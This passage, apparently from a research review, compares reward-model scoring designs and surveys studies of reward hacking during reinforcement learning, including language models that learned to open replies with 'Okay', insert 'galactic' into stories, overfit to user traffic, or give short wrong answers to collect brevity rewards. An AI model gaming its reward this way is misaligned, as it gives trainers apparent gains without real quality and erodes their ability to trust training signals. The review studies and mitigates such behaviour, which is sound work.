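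The scorer was a set of linear classifiers, one for each layer of the language model, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The main method trained them on last-token states. Deng and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the classifiers on averaged states before testing the average. If they didn't, the classifiers were tested on a kind of input they hadn't been trained on, which might explain why selection sometimes made safety worse. Deng and colleagues attribute the worse safety to irrelevant information in the averaged tokens. By contrast, when Razin and colleagues trained a scalar head on averaged states, it generalised in much the same way as the usual head.

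### Whether finer scores find the words people objected to

Scores for each token or sentence may only divide up the overall verdict without explaining it. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) defines a sentence's reward as the change in the model's score when that sentence is added. If the model simply added these rewards up, comparisons of full responses would not determine the reward for each sentence, just as they do not determine the reward for each token.

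The paper instead gives each sentence a weight learned through attention, and reports a 2.7% gain over a response-level model on RewardBench. The weighted model is therefore better at ranking whole responses, but the gain doesn't show that people disliked the sentences with low rewards, since they had only compared full responses.

Token scores learned this way can be hard to interpret. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows a token-level model that gives high rewards to some letters of a word and low rewards to the rest. It also gives high rewards to tokens in a sentence that the response has already repeated. Scoring longer segments fixed both problems, but the paper supports this with only two examples.

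Better labels can supply the missing information. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, took rejected responses and had the language model Claude 2 improve them with as few edits as possible. One response listed the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron, and the edit changed iron to aluminum. The token-level reward model then averages its token scores and learns to rank the edited version higher. If both versions have 20 tokens, differ in one, and the shared tokens keep their scores, the gap is

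$$R_{\text{edited}} - R_{\text{original}} = \frac{r_{\text{aluminum}} - r_{\text{iron}}}{20}$$

so training has to act on the word that changed. In practice the shared tokens after the edit can also change their scores, because their hidden states depend on it.

The edits helped far more than the token scores. After reinforcement learning, a model trained with token rewards won 51.6% of comparisons with a reference model. One trained on the same edited data with a single reward per response won 51.2%, and one trained the standard way on the original comparisons won 46.5%, each plus or minus 1.8 points. Claude also judged the comparisons, so the edited data may have trained the models to match Claude's judgments. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) applies a similar idea to wrong solutions. It takes token rewards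 from a model that rewrites those solutions, so the rewards again target correctness.

Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, use token scores for a different purpose, to estimate the final reward while a language model is still writing. Their Reward Transformer adds a second channel to every layer of the model, and this channel outputs a score at each token. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the mean of these scores, using preference labels from the reward model ArmoRM. Because each score estimates the final reward, a low score at a token means the response is going badly by that point, but the cause may be much earlier.

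Zhang and colleagues compared their design, the Reward Transformer, with adapters, which add a small network only on top of the language model. They measured how well the score at each point in a response agreed with ArmoRM's assessment. The Reward Transformer, with 35.7 million extra parameters, did better than a four-layer adapter with 50.3 million. All the models shared the same pooling rule, so the advantage comes from reading every layer. Using the scores to search for better continuations beat ordinary decoding 79.7% of the time, but ArmoRM provided both the labels and the evaluation.

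The most direct way to find out which parts of a response people object to is to ask them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted the parts they liked in green and the parts they disliked in red. *Text2Grad* (2025) has GPT-4o mark the spans instead and checks that they are exact quotes from the response. Fewer than 2.5% failed that check, but it doesn't test whether a person would object to the same spans. Researchers could use human highlights to test whether a token-level reward model gives low scores to the words people dislike. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran such a test, so their results don't establish whether the models find people's objections or mostly spread the overall score across the response.

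### When the pooling rule matters

Work outside reward modeling helps explain why the results vary so much. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared the mean with the last token by fine-tuning a three-billion-parameter Llama model with four random seeds for each rule. The mean did better on one dataset (an F1 of 0.864 against 0.853), and the last token did better on the other (0.866 against 0.851). Yang and colleagues' joint reward model lost only 0.2 points when the mean replaced the last token. During fine-tuning, attention can move information from anywhere in the text into the last token, so the model can adapt to either rule.

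Without that training, the last token may not contain the useful information. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses hidden states, without step labels, to find the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. On one test, its basic method found the right step 39.15% of the time when it averaged a step's tokens and 29.10% when it used only the step's last token. The paper attributes this difference to the last token's hidden state mostly reflecting what comes next, which is what a language model learns to predict. On another test, both versions found the right step 21.01% of the time.

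*Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports even larger differences on the Banking classification task. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 45.1% accurate with the last token, 75.3% with the maximum, 83.0% with the sum and 87.6% with the average. The low accuracy with the last token suggests that the language model had little or no chance to adapt to the task.

Fine-tuning does not always make the last token a good summary of a text. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) trained a small reward model for each user to pick the text closest to that user's own writing, as measured by word overlap. When the models used the last token instead of the mean over tokens, their picks scored 12.46%, below the 13.58% of random picks. Training used only one person's data per model and updated only a small set of added weights, which may have been too little for the last token to become a good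 summary.

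## What probes of trained reward models reveal

Researchers can also study reward models after training, by using them to score carefully chosen texts or by examining their hidden states. These probes show which features a model rewards but seldom why, because released models usually differ in base model, preference data and training method at once. Models with the same scoring design often disagree widely. In the few comparisons that held at least one factor fixed, researchers traced large differences to the base model and the training. They found a large effect of scoring format only in language models that had no reward training.

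### Every possible one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Gemma 2 each scored about 256,000 answers, and those based on Llama 3 about 128,000. All ten did well on RewardBench, and each gives a single number to one response at a time.

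Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to very different words. The top words were "LOVE" and "felicity" for the model based on Gemma, and "freedom" for the one based on Llama. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to violent words and slurs, while the Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, perhaps because those words appear mainly in rejected training examples.

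The researchers then compared the models with people, using a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. On the site's roughly 7,500 items, the average Kendall correlation between two reward models' rankings was 0.55, so they put about 78% of item pairs in the same order. The average correlation between a model and the website's users was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The users aren't a representative sample, but that doesn't explain why the models disagree with one another.

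These disagreements make it risky to attribute a difference between two trained models to their scoring designs. If ten models that each output a single number rank more than a fifth of pairs differently, a scalar-head model and a pairwise model could differ that much for reasons unrelated to their designs.

One-token answers also can't reveal differences between pooling rules, because the last, mean, sum, maximum and minimum of a single token score are all equal.

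Common words tended to score higher. Word frequency had a significant positive effect in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues also controlled for how positive each word is. The effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The preference for common words is well supported for "worst" but much less so for "best". The researchers suggest that it comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words.

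The wording of the prompt also changed how sensitive the models were to sentiment. For the prompt about the best thing, the scores of nine models varied more with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. For the prompt about the worst thing, five models showed the opposite pattern. Some tokens scored similarly on both prompts, so one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other. Many tokens scored badly on both, as nonsense should, but evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both.

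### Values from the base model

In the same study, models built on the same base model tended to rank tokens similarly. But three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than eight billion, so the effects of base model and size were hard to separate.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested how the base model affects a reward model's scores. The ten released models scored words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", as answers to 54 prompts. On positive prompts, such as one for the greatest thing ever, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, such as one for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as expected if the models value agency and communion differently. On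 average, a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words. A Llama model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a three-billion-parameter Llama and a two-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. In other runs, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between the Llama and Gemma models. Models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

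The gap was also large in a released pair of models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. These models keep the language model's output layer and are trained with an extra term that preserves its ability to write text. This setup may also preserve the language model's values, but the cause of the gap is uncertain because the data and loss also differed from those of the other models.

An implicit reward might inherit these values differently. Before training, the language model and its reference model are identical, so the log ratio is zero for every response. The base model's initial word preferences therefore cancel, though it can still influence what the model learns in training. These preferences don't cancel if there is no reference model. The benchmark paper *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model's log probability alone in that case, so any response that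 is likely under the base model starts with a high score.

### What linear probes find in the hidden state

A probe in the narrower sense is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. *Probing Preference Representations* uses such probes in MRMBench, a set of six tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, the researchers freeze the reward model and train one linear layer to predict a human label from the hidden state at the end of a response. The easy version has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

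No model did best on every task. On the hard version, a General Preference Model based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the best average, 67.0%. It scored 87.3% on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness, which was still the highest correctness score in the main results.

Some of the scores probably reflect the mix of labels more than the models. At least five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity task, which suggests that their probes gave every response the more common label. The smallest scalar-head model, RM-Gemma-2B, scored 54.5% on easy harmlessness and 45.5% on hard harmlessness. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one probe labeled every response harmful and the other labeled every response harmless.

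A successful probe also doesn't show that the reward uses the information the probe found. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for helpfulness and one for verbosity, and the scalar head's weights are (1, 0). A probe can read verbosity perfectly, but verbosity doesn't affect the score. A probe is even weaker evidence for an implicit reward model, because the model computes its token probabilities before it reaches the final hidden state that the probe reads.

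The comparison between designs is also weak. On the easy version, the General Preference Model averaged 79.6% and QRM, which shares its base model but outputs a single score, averaged 77.9%. However, the two models came from different developers. The paper's five baselines, all with ordinary scalar heads, ranged from 68.5% to 75.2% depending on the base model.

MRMBench seems to predict how useful a reward model will be. The researchers trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, then used each to train the same language model. On every dimension, probe accuracy correlated with the language model's win rate at above 0.8. However, the reward models differed only in size and amount of training data, so the result may not hold across scoring designs. Almost any measure that improves with more data would also correlate with the win rate.

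### Rewording and noise

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change to the text. Five add noise to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the responses by swapping in synonyms, lengthening them, adding formatting, translating them, or translating and formatting them together. For each pair, the test measures the model's confidence in the better response before the change ($M_i$) and after it ($M_i'$). The effect size is the average drop divided by its standard deviation:

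$$\hat e = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(M_i - M_i')}{\operatorname{sd}(M_i - M_i')}, \qquad M_i = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

On chat, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms did so for 20. Zang and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface wording than on meaning. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code.

Of the 26 models, 21 had scalar heads, three were generative and two were implicit reward models. Of the two implicit models, Tulu 2 had no significant drop on any of the ten tests, while SOLAR had the largest effect in the study, 0.91 for added formatting. Tulu 2 was also stable under synonyms, contrary to what the earlier paraphrase experiments with implicit rewards would suggest. Because there were only two implicit models, the effects of their training could easily outweigh any effect of their shared design.

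The confidence measure makes designs harder to compare. Reducing a score gap from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers confidence from 0.71 to 0.67, but reducing a gap from 9 to 7 lowers it by less than 0.001. Score scales can differ between designs, so the same relative change may look larger in one than in another. Dividing by the standard deviation only partly corrects for this.

### Length, confidence and agreement

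Reward models with the same scoring design can have opposite length biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five scalar-head models a wrong answer to a math problem, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model based on DeBERTa chose between the answers of similar length at close to chance, but usually preferred the long correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer responses are over-represented among chosen responses in preference data, which can teach a model to reward length. Developers curated the newer models' data to prevent this, and Fein and colleagues say such efforts can overcorrect.

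All five models also penalised doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

With a scalar head, a simple correction is available because the score is linear in the last hidden state. If $p$ is a direction of length one that represents verbosity, removing it changes the score to

$$r' = r - (p^\top h)(w^\top p)$$

Suppose $w^\top p$ is 0.4, and $p^\top h$ is 3 for a wordy response and 1 for a concise one. The wordy response then loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, and the concise one loses 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. In the DeBERTa model, this correction reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong answers also reduced agreement with right ones or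 caused other problems.

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared scalar-head models with judges that write text. They took pairs of responses that people had labeled and altered the worse one, for example by making it longer, more assertive, more flattering or better formatted. They then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Several studies tested the same models, so their results can be compared. Two of the models in the table below share a training pipeline, Skywork V2, but have different bases. The third, from the Allen Institute for AI, has the same base as one of them but different training. The last is an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge.

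| Measure | Skywork V2 on Qwen3 8B | Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute model on Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B as a prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts reversed, nine biases | 11.4% | 11.4% | 23.3% | 20.8% |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 24% | 31% | 58% | not tested |
| Correlation between preferred confidence level and correctness | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.27 | not tested |
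| Text changes that significantly lowered confidence, out of ten | 2 | 6 | not tested | 5 |

The effect of changing the base model or training varies by measure. Changing the training while keeping the same Llama base doubled the share of reversed verdicts and nearly doubled agreement with wrong answers. Changing the base while keeping the same training did not affect reversed verdicts, but nearly doubled the correlation between confidence and correctness and tripled the number of harmful text changes.

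The prompted Qwen3 judge was worse than the scalar-head model on the same base in both tests that included it. But it had no reward training, so the difference can't be attributed to the scalar head. Across nine biases, five scalar-head models built on Llama 3.1 8B had 11.4% to 26.6% of their correct verdicts reversed. Selene, a judge fine-tuned from the same base, had 27.6% reversed. The scalar-head models differ from each other about as much as Selene differs from the best of them.

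Zhou and colleagues also report that scalar-head models are more vulnerable to gender and race biases, but the evidence is mixed. Their test adds a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better response. Selene did better than all five scalar-head models on race, but the prompted Qwen3 judge did worse than the scalar-head model built on the same base model, with 29.5% of verdicts reversed compared with 18.0%. The test had no neutral statement for comparison, so a model might penalise the added statement simply because it is irrelevant.

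Benchmark results conflict for implicit reward models too. Liu and colleagues found that these models did better than their scalar-head counterparts on RMBench, while *RewardBench* (2024) found that they generalised poorly to popular preference test sets and varied more.

### The same judge with one response or two

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* varies the scoring format while keeping the model fixed. The researchers prompted four language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, either to rate each response from 1 to 7 or to choose between two. They first recorded which response each model preferred. Then they had another language model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, and checked whether it now won.

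The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge read both responses together and in 9% when it rated them separately. Across the four models, the rate ranged from 32% to 38% when the responses were read together and from 9% to 10% when they were rated separately, so the format mattered far more than the choice of model.

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that joint reading increases the influence of style, but it has limits. Rewriting may have improved some answers, in which case the judge was right to change its verdict. A low flip rate can also mean that a judge's ratings hardly respond to anything. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, separate ratings were tied at least 84% of the time, while at most 7.3% of direct comparisons were. These judges also had no reward training. The trained judge that Jian and colleagues tested in both formats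 showed no consistent increase in its reliance on style when it read responses together, so training may remove much of the effect.

### A test that would separate the causes

These probes of trained reward models show that the base model and the training can each change a bias by a factor of two or more. None of the probes changed the scoring design alone, so they give no comparable estimate of its effect. That effect could be small, or differences in data and base model could be hiding it.

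Researchers could measure the effect of scoring design by training every design on every combination of base model and dataset, using the same loss and several random seeds. Four designs, two base models, two datasets and three seeds would make 48 reward models. Each model would then score the same responses before and after edits that change only length, formatting, confidence or agreement with the user. The responses would need to be many tokens long so that different pooling rules could produce different scores. To put the designs on a common scale, researchers would divide each change in score by the standard deviation of that model's scores. A pairwise model would compare the original and the edited version each against the same third response.

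If summing token scores increased the preference for length with both base models and both datasets, and the increase was larger than the variation between seeds, the scoring design would be the likely cause. If the preference appeared with only one dataset, the data would be at least partly responsible. A first test could apply these edits to the matched scalar-head and implicit models that Razin and colleagues have already trained, which would take little compute.

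## What happens when a language model is trained against each kind of score

A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of responses doesn't show which score is safer to train against, because reinforcement learning makes the language model's responses less like those in the pairs. In the closest comparison of scoring designs for text, the more expressive design led to longer responses. In image generation, researchers reduced visible reward hacking by converting the reward model's scores into win rates, without changing the reward model itself. In other cases, reward hacking appeared with an ordinary scalar score used in the usual way.

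### Two equally accurate reward models

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained two reward models on clinical psychologists' preferences between counseling replies. Their test accuracies were 78.48% and 78.61%. The second model had learned from about 15,000 extra pairs, which the researchers built to discourage habits that a language model had exploited in the first. Yet language models trained against either one followed the same course. Their scores on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The habits they exploited were mostly different, so the extra pairs had moved the reward model's errors without making it safe. (Each chosen response in those pairs had to score in the top quarter under the original model, which may have passed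 on some of its errors.)

Accuracy can also fall quickly as the responses change. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved a language model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on that month's batch, but only 55.8% to 57.5% accurate on three later batches. Retraining on each new batch restored accuracy on that batch to between 72% and 74%. The later batches differed in their users and conversations as well as in the chat model, so reinforcement learning caused only part of the shift.

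### How GRPO turns scores into a training signal

Many recent experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that Song and colleagues used to train their judge. It compares each response's score $r_i$ with the scores of a whole group of responses to the same prompt, and turns the result into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in responses with negative advantages. GRPO also limits how far one update can change a response's probability, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

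Suppose a language model writes four answers to the wine-stain question. The table shows the advantages for two possible sets of scores.

| Response | Close scores | Spread-out scores | Advantage in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 5 | −1.07 |
| B | 7.01 | 6 | −0.53 |
| C | 7.02 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 7.05 | 10 | 1.60 |

The gaps between scores in the second set are 100 times larger, but the advantages are identical. Even if the close scores differ only because of noise, training still pushes the model hard towards D.

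Subtracting the mean removes any constant that depends only on the prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. Dividing by $\sigma$ also removes the scale of the scores, so only their order and relative spacing affect the advantages. In versions of GRPO that skip the division, the close scores give advantages between −0.02 and 0.03, so the group has little influence on the update.

### Win rates instead of scores

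In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame the division for reward hacking in image generation. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images for each. When the reward was a pointwise score, the score kept rising while the images got worse. With HPSv2 scores, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward scores, they drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

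Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, compares the images in a group two at a time, and each image's reward is the share of the others that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

where $G$ is the number of images. GRPO then normalizes the win rates as it would normalize scores. Wang and colleagues saw neither oversaturation nor darkening with this method.

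The method changes both the reward model and the form of the reward. To separate the two, an ablation used UnifiedReward's ordinary scores, compared them in pairs and trained on the resulting win rates. UniGenBench and GenEval test whether an image matches its prompt.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
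| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The drift toward dark images was much weaker when training used win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores. The reward model was the same and still scored each image alone, so the improvement came from how training used the scores rather than from the scoring design.

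On UniGenBench, switching to the pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, accounts for 5.14 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.84-point lead over raw scores, and converting the scores into win rates accounts for only 0.70. But UnifiedReward-Think was trained separately, so its advantage may not come from comparing two images. The benchmarks also don't measure the darkening. The generator trained on raw UnifiedReward scores beat the original on both benchmarks and on three independent measures of image quality, even as its images grew too dark. The evidence that win rates reduced the hacking therefore rests on sample images.

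Wang and colleagues argue that close scores create an "illusory advantage" because the gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma$. But the scores' distances from the mean shrink along with $\sigma$, so the average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal. The same is true of win rates, so they also amplify trivial differences. For example, the four close scores above have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

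Win rates limit the influence of an extreme score. If one image in eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.65 with raw scores and 1.53 with win rates. A reward model that overrates dark images may give a few of them extreme scores, so this limit could explain the weaker drift, though the ablation doesn't test that.

Comparing every pair took 7 seconds per training step, while scoring each image took 3. Given the number of comparisons, each pair appears to have been compared in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position could affect the win rates. Random errors did limited harm. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92.

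It's uncertain how much of this carries over to text. GRPO uses the same arithmetic for text, but Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, consider reward models for images more prone to hacking. Baldo and colleagues skipped the division by $\sigma$ and their language models still exploited the reward, so skipping it doesn't prevent hacking in text.

### A preference model with several dimensions

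In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared scoring designs on text. They trained ordinary scalar-head models and General Preference Models, which compare vectors instead of single numbers, on the same preference data at two sizes. Each vector had six dimensions, grouped into three blocks of two.

The paper reports results for two existing methods, SPPO and GPO, which repeatedly collect a batch of responses and then train on it. SPPO trains on each response's win rate against other responses, and GPO trains on its average score against them. The paper also compares its own method, GPRL, with GRPO trained on scalar scores. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for the judge's preference for long responses.

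| Training method | Reward model size | Win rate, scalar | Win rate, vector | Average length, scalar | Average length, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2 billion | 40.01% | 36.06% | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| SPPO | 8 billion | 42.55% | 39.45% | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| GPO | 2 billion | 42.21% | 37.74% | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| GPO | 8 billion | 40.37% | 38.98% | 1,969 | 3,249 |
| GRPO (scalar) or GPRL (vector) | 2 billion | 39.87% | 51.08% | 1,925 | 1,699 |
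| GRPO (scalar) or GPRL (vector) | 8 billion | 41.92% | 56.51% | 1,893 | 1,600 |

The SPPO and GPO rows compare scoring designs under the same training method. In all four, the vector model led to responses that were 17% to 65% longer and had a lower win rate after the length correction. Without the correction, their win rate was higher, as one would expect if the language model had learned to write longer responses for a judge that favors longer ones. This is the clearest sign that a scoring design can affect hacking, although the scale of the scores may also have differed between the designs.

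The same rows include a rough text counterpart to Wang and colleagues' ablation. SPPO and GPO use the same scalar reward model, but SPPO trains on win rates and GPO trains on scores. Win rates led to slightly shorter responses with both reward model sizes, but performance was 2.2 points better with the larger model and 2.2 points worse with the smaller one. Neither method is GRPO, but these results show no consistent gain from using win rates in text.

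GPRL reverses the result for the vector model by using its output differently. In each block $l$, it averages a response's scores against the rest of the group, which gives $\hat s_{i,l}$. It normalizes each block separately and only then adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{l=1}^{k}\lambda_l\,\frac{\hat s_{i,l}-\mu_l}{\sigma_l}$$

The weights $\lambda_l$ depend on the prompt. A controller tracks each block's share of the variation in scores. If these shares drift too far from their starting values, the controller lowers the weights of the blocks whose shares have grown and strengthens the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

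Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL rejects a response if its weighted gain on one block is smaller than its total weighted losses on the others. With equal weights, a gain of 1 on one block and losses of 0.6 on each of two others add up to −0.2. But a scalar score that added the same qualities with the same weights would also reject the response, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage over every scalar reward. The ability to represent cycles is also unlikely to explain GPRL's improvement, because the responses in an evenly balanced cycle all have the same average score, so none has an advantage over the others.

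In the ablations, GPRL's win rate was 44.21% with one block, 56.51% with three, and 55.74% with six. Normalizing the three blocks together instead of separately lowered the win rate to 52.34% and increased the average length to 2,104. Switching off the controller lowered the win rate by 3.67 points. With one block, there is nothing to normalize separately or to rebalance, so both effects may contribute to the 12.3 points gained by going from one block to three. If they add up, they explain 7.8 of those points and leave about 4.5 for the extra dimensions themselves. No run removed both, so this division is approximate.

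The controller's contribution is also puzzling. It acts when drift exceeds 0.2, but drift without it was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch with the larger reward model. Drift may have crossed the threshold earlier in training. By the fifth epoch, the result was 8.65 points lower without the controller.

### A check with a second scoring design

Nie and colleagues trained a pointwise and a pairwise reward model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used the pointwise score in reinforcement learning, and used both models to estimate how often a new chat model beats the old one. A language model that scores well by exploiting the pointwise model's errors might not score well on the pairwise one.

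In a controlled test on the same preference data, the pairwise model was slightly more accurate than the pointwise model. Across three ways of preparing the training labels, its lead was 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points on pairs where three annotators agreed and 0.5 to 2.6 points on pairs with one randomly chosen label. Before training, the two models were almost equal on the pairs with full agreement, at 66.8% and 67.1%. The pairwise model therefore has some information that the pointwise model lacks, but two models that learn from the same labels probably share many errors.

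The project's clearest case of hacking was in the twelfth version of the chat model, though no disagreement between the designs revealed it. This version's reward-model win rate was 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live test against the previous version, a measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chat model had overfitted to the user traffic the reward model was based on. They now treat a reward-model win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning.

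The charted win rates for each version are split by kind of traffic, not by scoring design, so they can't show how often the pointwise and pairwise models disagreed or which was right. Because every version was trained on pointwise scores, the project also can't show whether training on pairwise verdicts would have avoided the failure. The project measured success by engagement, which isn't the same as response quality.

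Two chat models started from the same checkpoint, but one trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from older versions. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher for the first model than for the second.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues kept a standard pointwise reward model and tried to correct its errors as they appeared. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reads 32 recent responses every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward, and describes them as penalties. A second model checks every new response against the current list, and the training reward becomes

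$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\,n(x,y)$$

where $n$ is the number of penalties that apply. A response with a score of 1.2 and two bad habits receives 0.2. The list drops a penalty once no response in a sample triggers it.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps, using their own reward model for counseling and a public one for fiction. They tracked quality with separate benchmarks.

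| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. For fiction, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

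GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counseling benchmark, which might have favored Dynalize. But a different judge, Kimi-K3, also scored Dynalize higher at step 200, by 4.06 to 3.54. Dynalize slowed the decline but didn't stop it, since both final scores are below their peaks.

Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies do it. Scoring a single reply can't detect this habit, and neither can comparing two replies to the same prompt, because the shared opening counts as a tie. Dynalize can detect it because it examines replies across many prompts. The researchers also tried training on whole conversations, which gave the reward model access to earlier replies, but reward hacking still occurred.

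### When the rewards are accurate but the sum is not

Reward hacking doesn't require a learned reward model. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on math problems with two rewards that a program can check, one point for a correct answer and one point for using fewer than 200 tokens. If a full solution is right 40% of the time but always too long, and a bare guess is short enough but right only 10% of the time, the solution averages 0.4 points and the guess 1.1, so training favors guessing.

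A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on correctness alone solved 63.4% of problems within four attempts. Adding the brevity reward cut this to 22.0%, and responses averaged nine tokens. Skipping the division by $\sigma$ gave 21.2%, and normalizing each reward separately gave 21.7%. Taking the smaller of the two rewards, so that a short wrong answer gets no reward, still gave only 21.9%.

GPRL also normalizes each reward separately, so it may have the same problem. Equal variance stops one reward from dominating because of its size, but the language model may still pursue whichever reward is easiest to obtain. Li and colleagues got better results by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. A wrong answer earned 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. The model then solved 58.1% of the problems, with responses 44% shorter than when it was trained on correctness alone.

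### Rewards for steps and tokens

In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether finer-grained rewards help a language model learn mathematics. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO and measured its average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Rewarding only the final answer gave 48.0%. Adding an existing process reward model's reward for each reasoning step gave 50.6%. Dividing each step's reward unevenly among its tokens gave 53.8%.

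Their method estimates how much the step's score would change if a padding token replaced a given token. Replacing every token in turn would be slow, so it uses the gradient of the score to approximate all the changes at once. Each token's share $w_i$ is the size of its estimated effect divided by the total for the step, and its reward is

$$R_i = R_{\text{step}} + 0.5\,w_i\,R_{\text{step}}$$

If a bad step has a reward of −0.8, a token that accounts for 60% of the total effect receives −1.04, and one that accounts for 10% receives −0.84.

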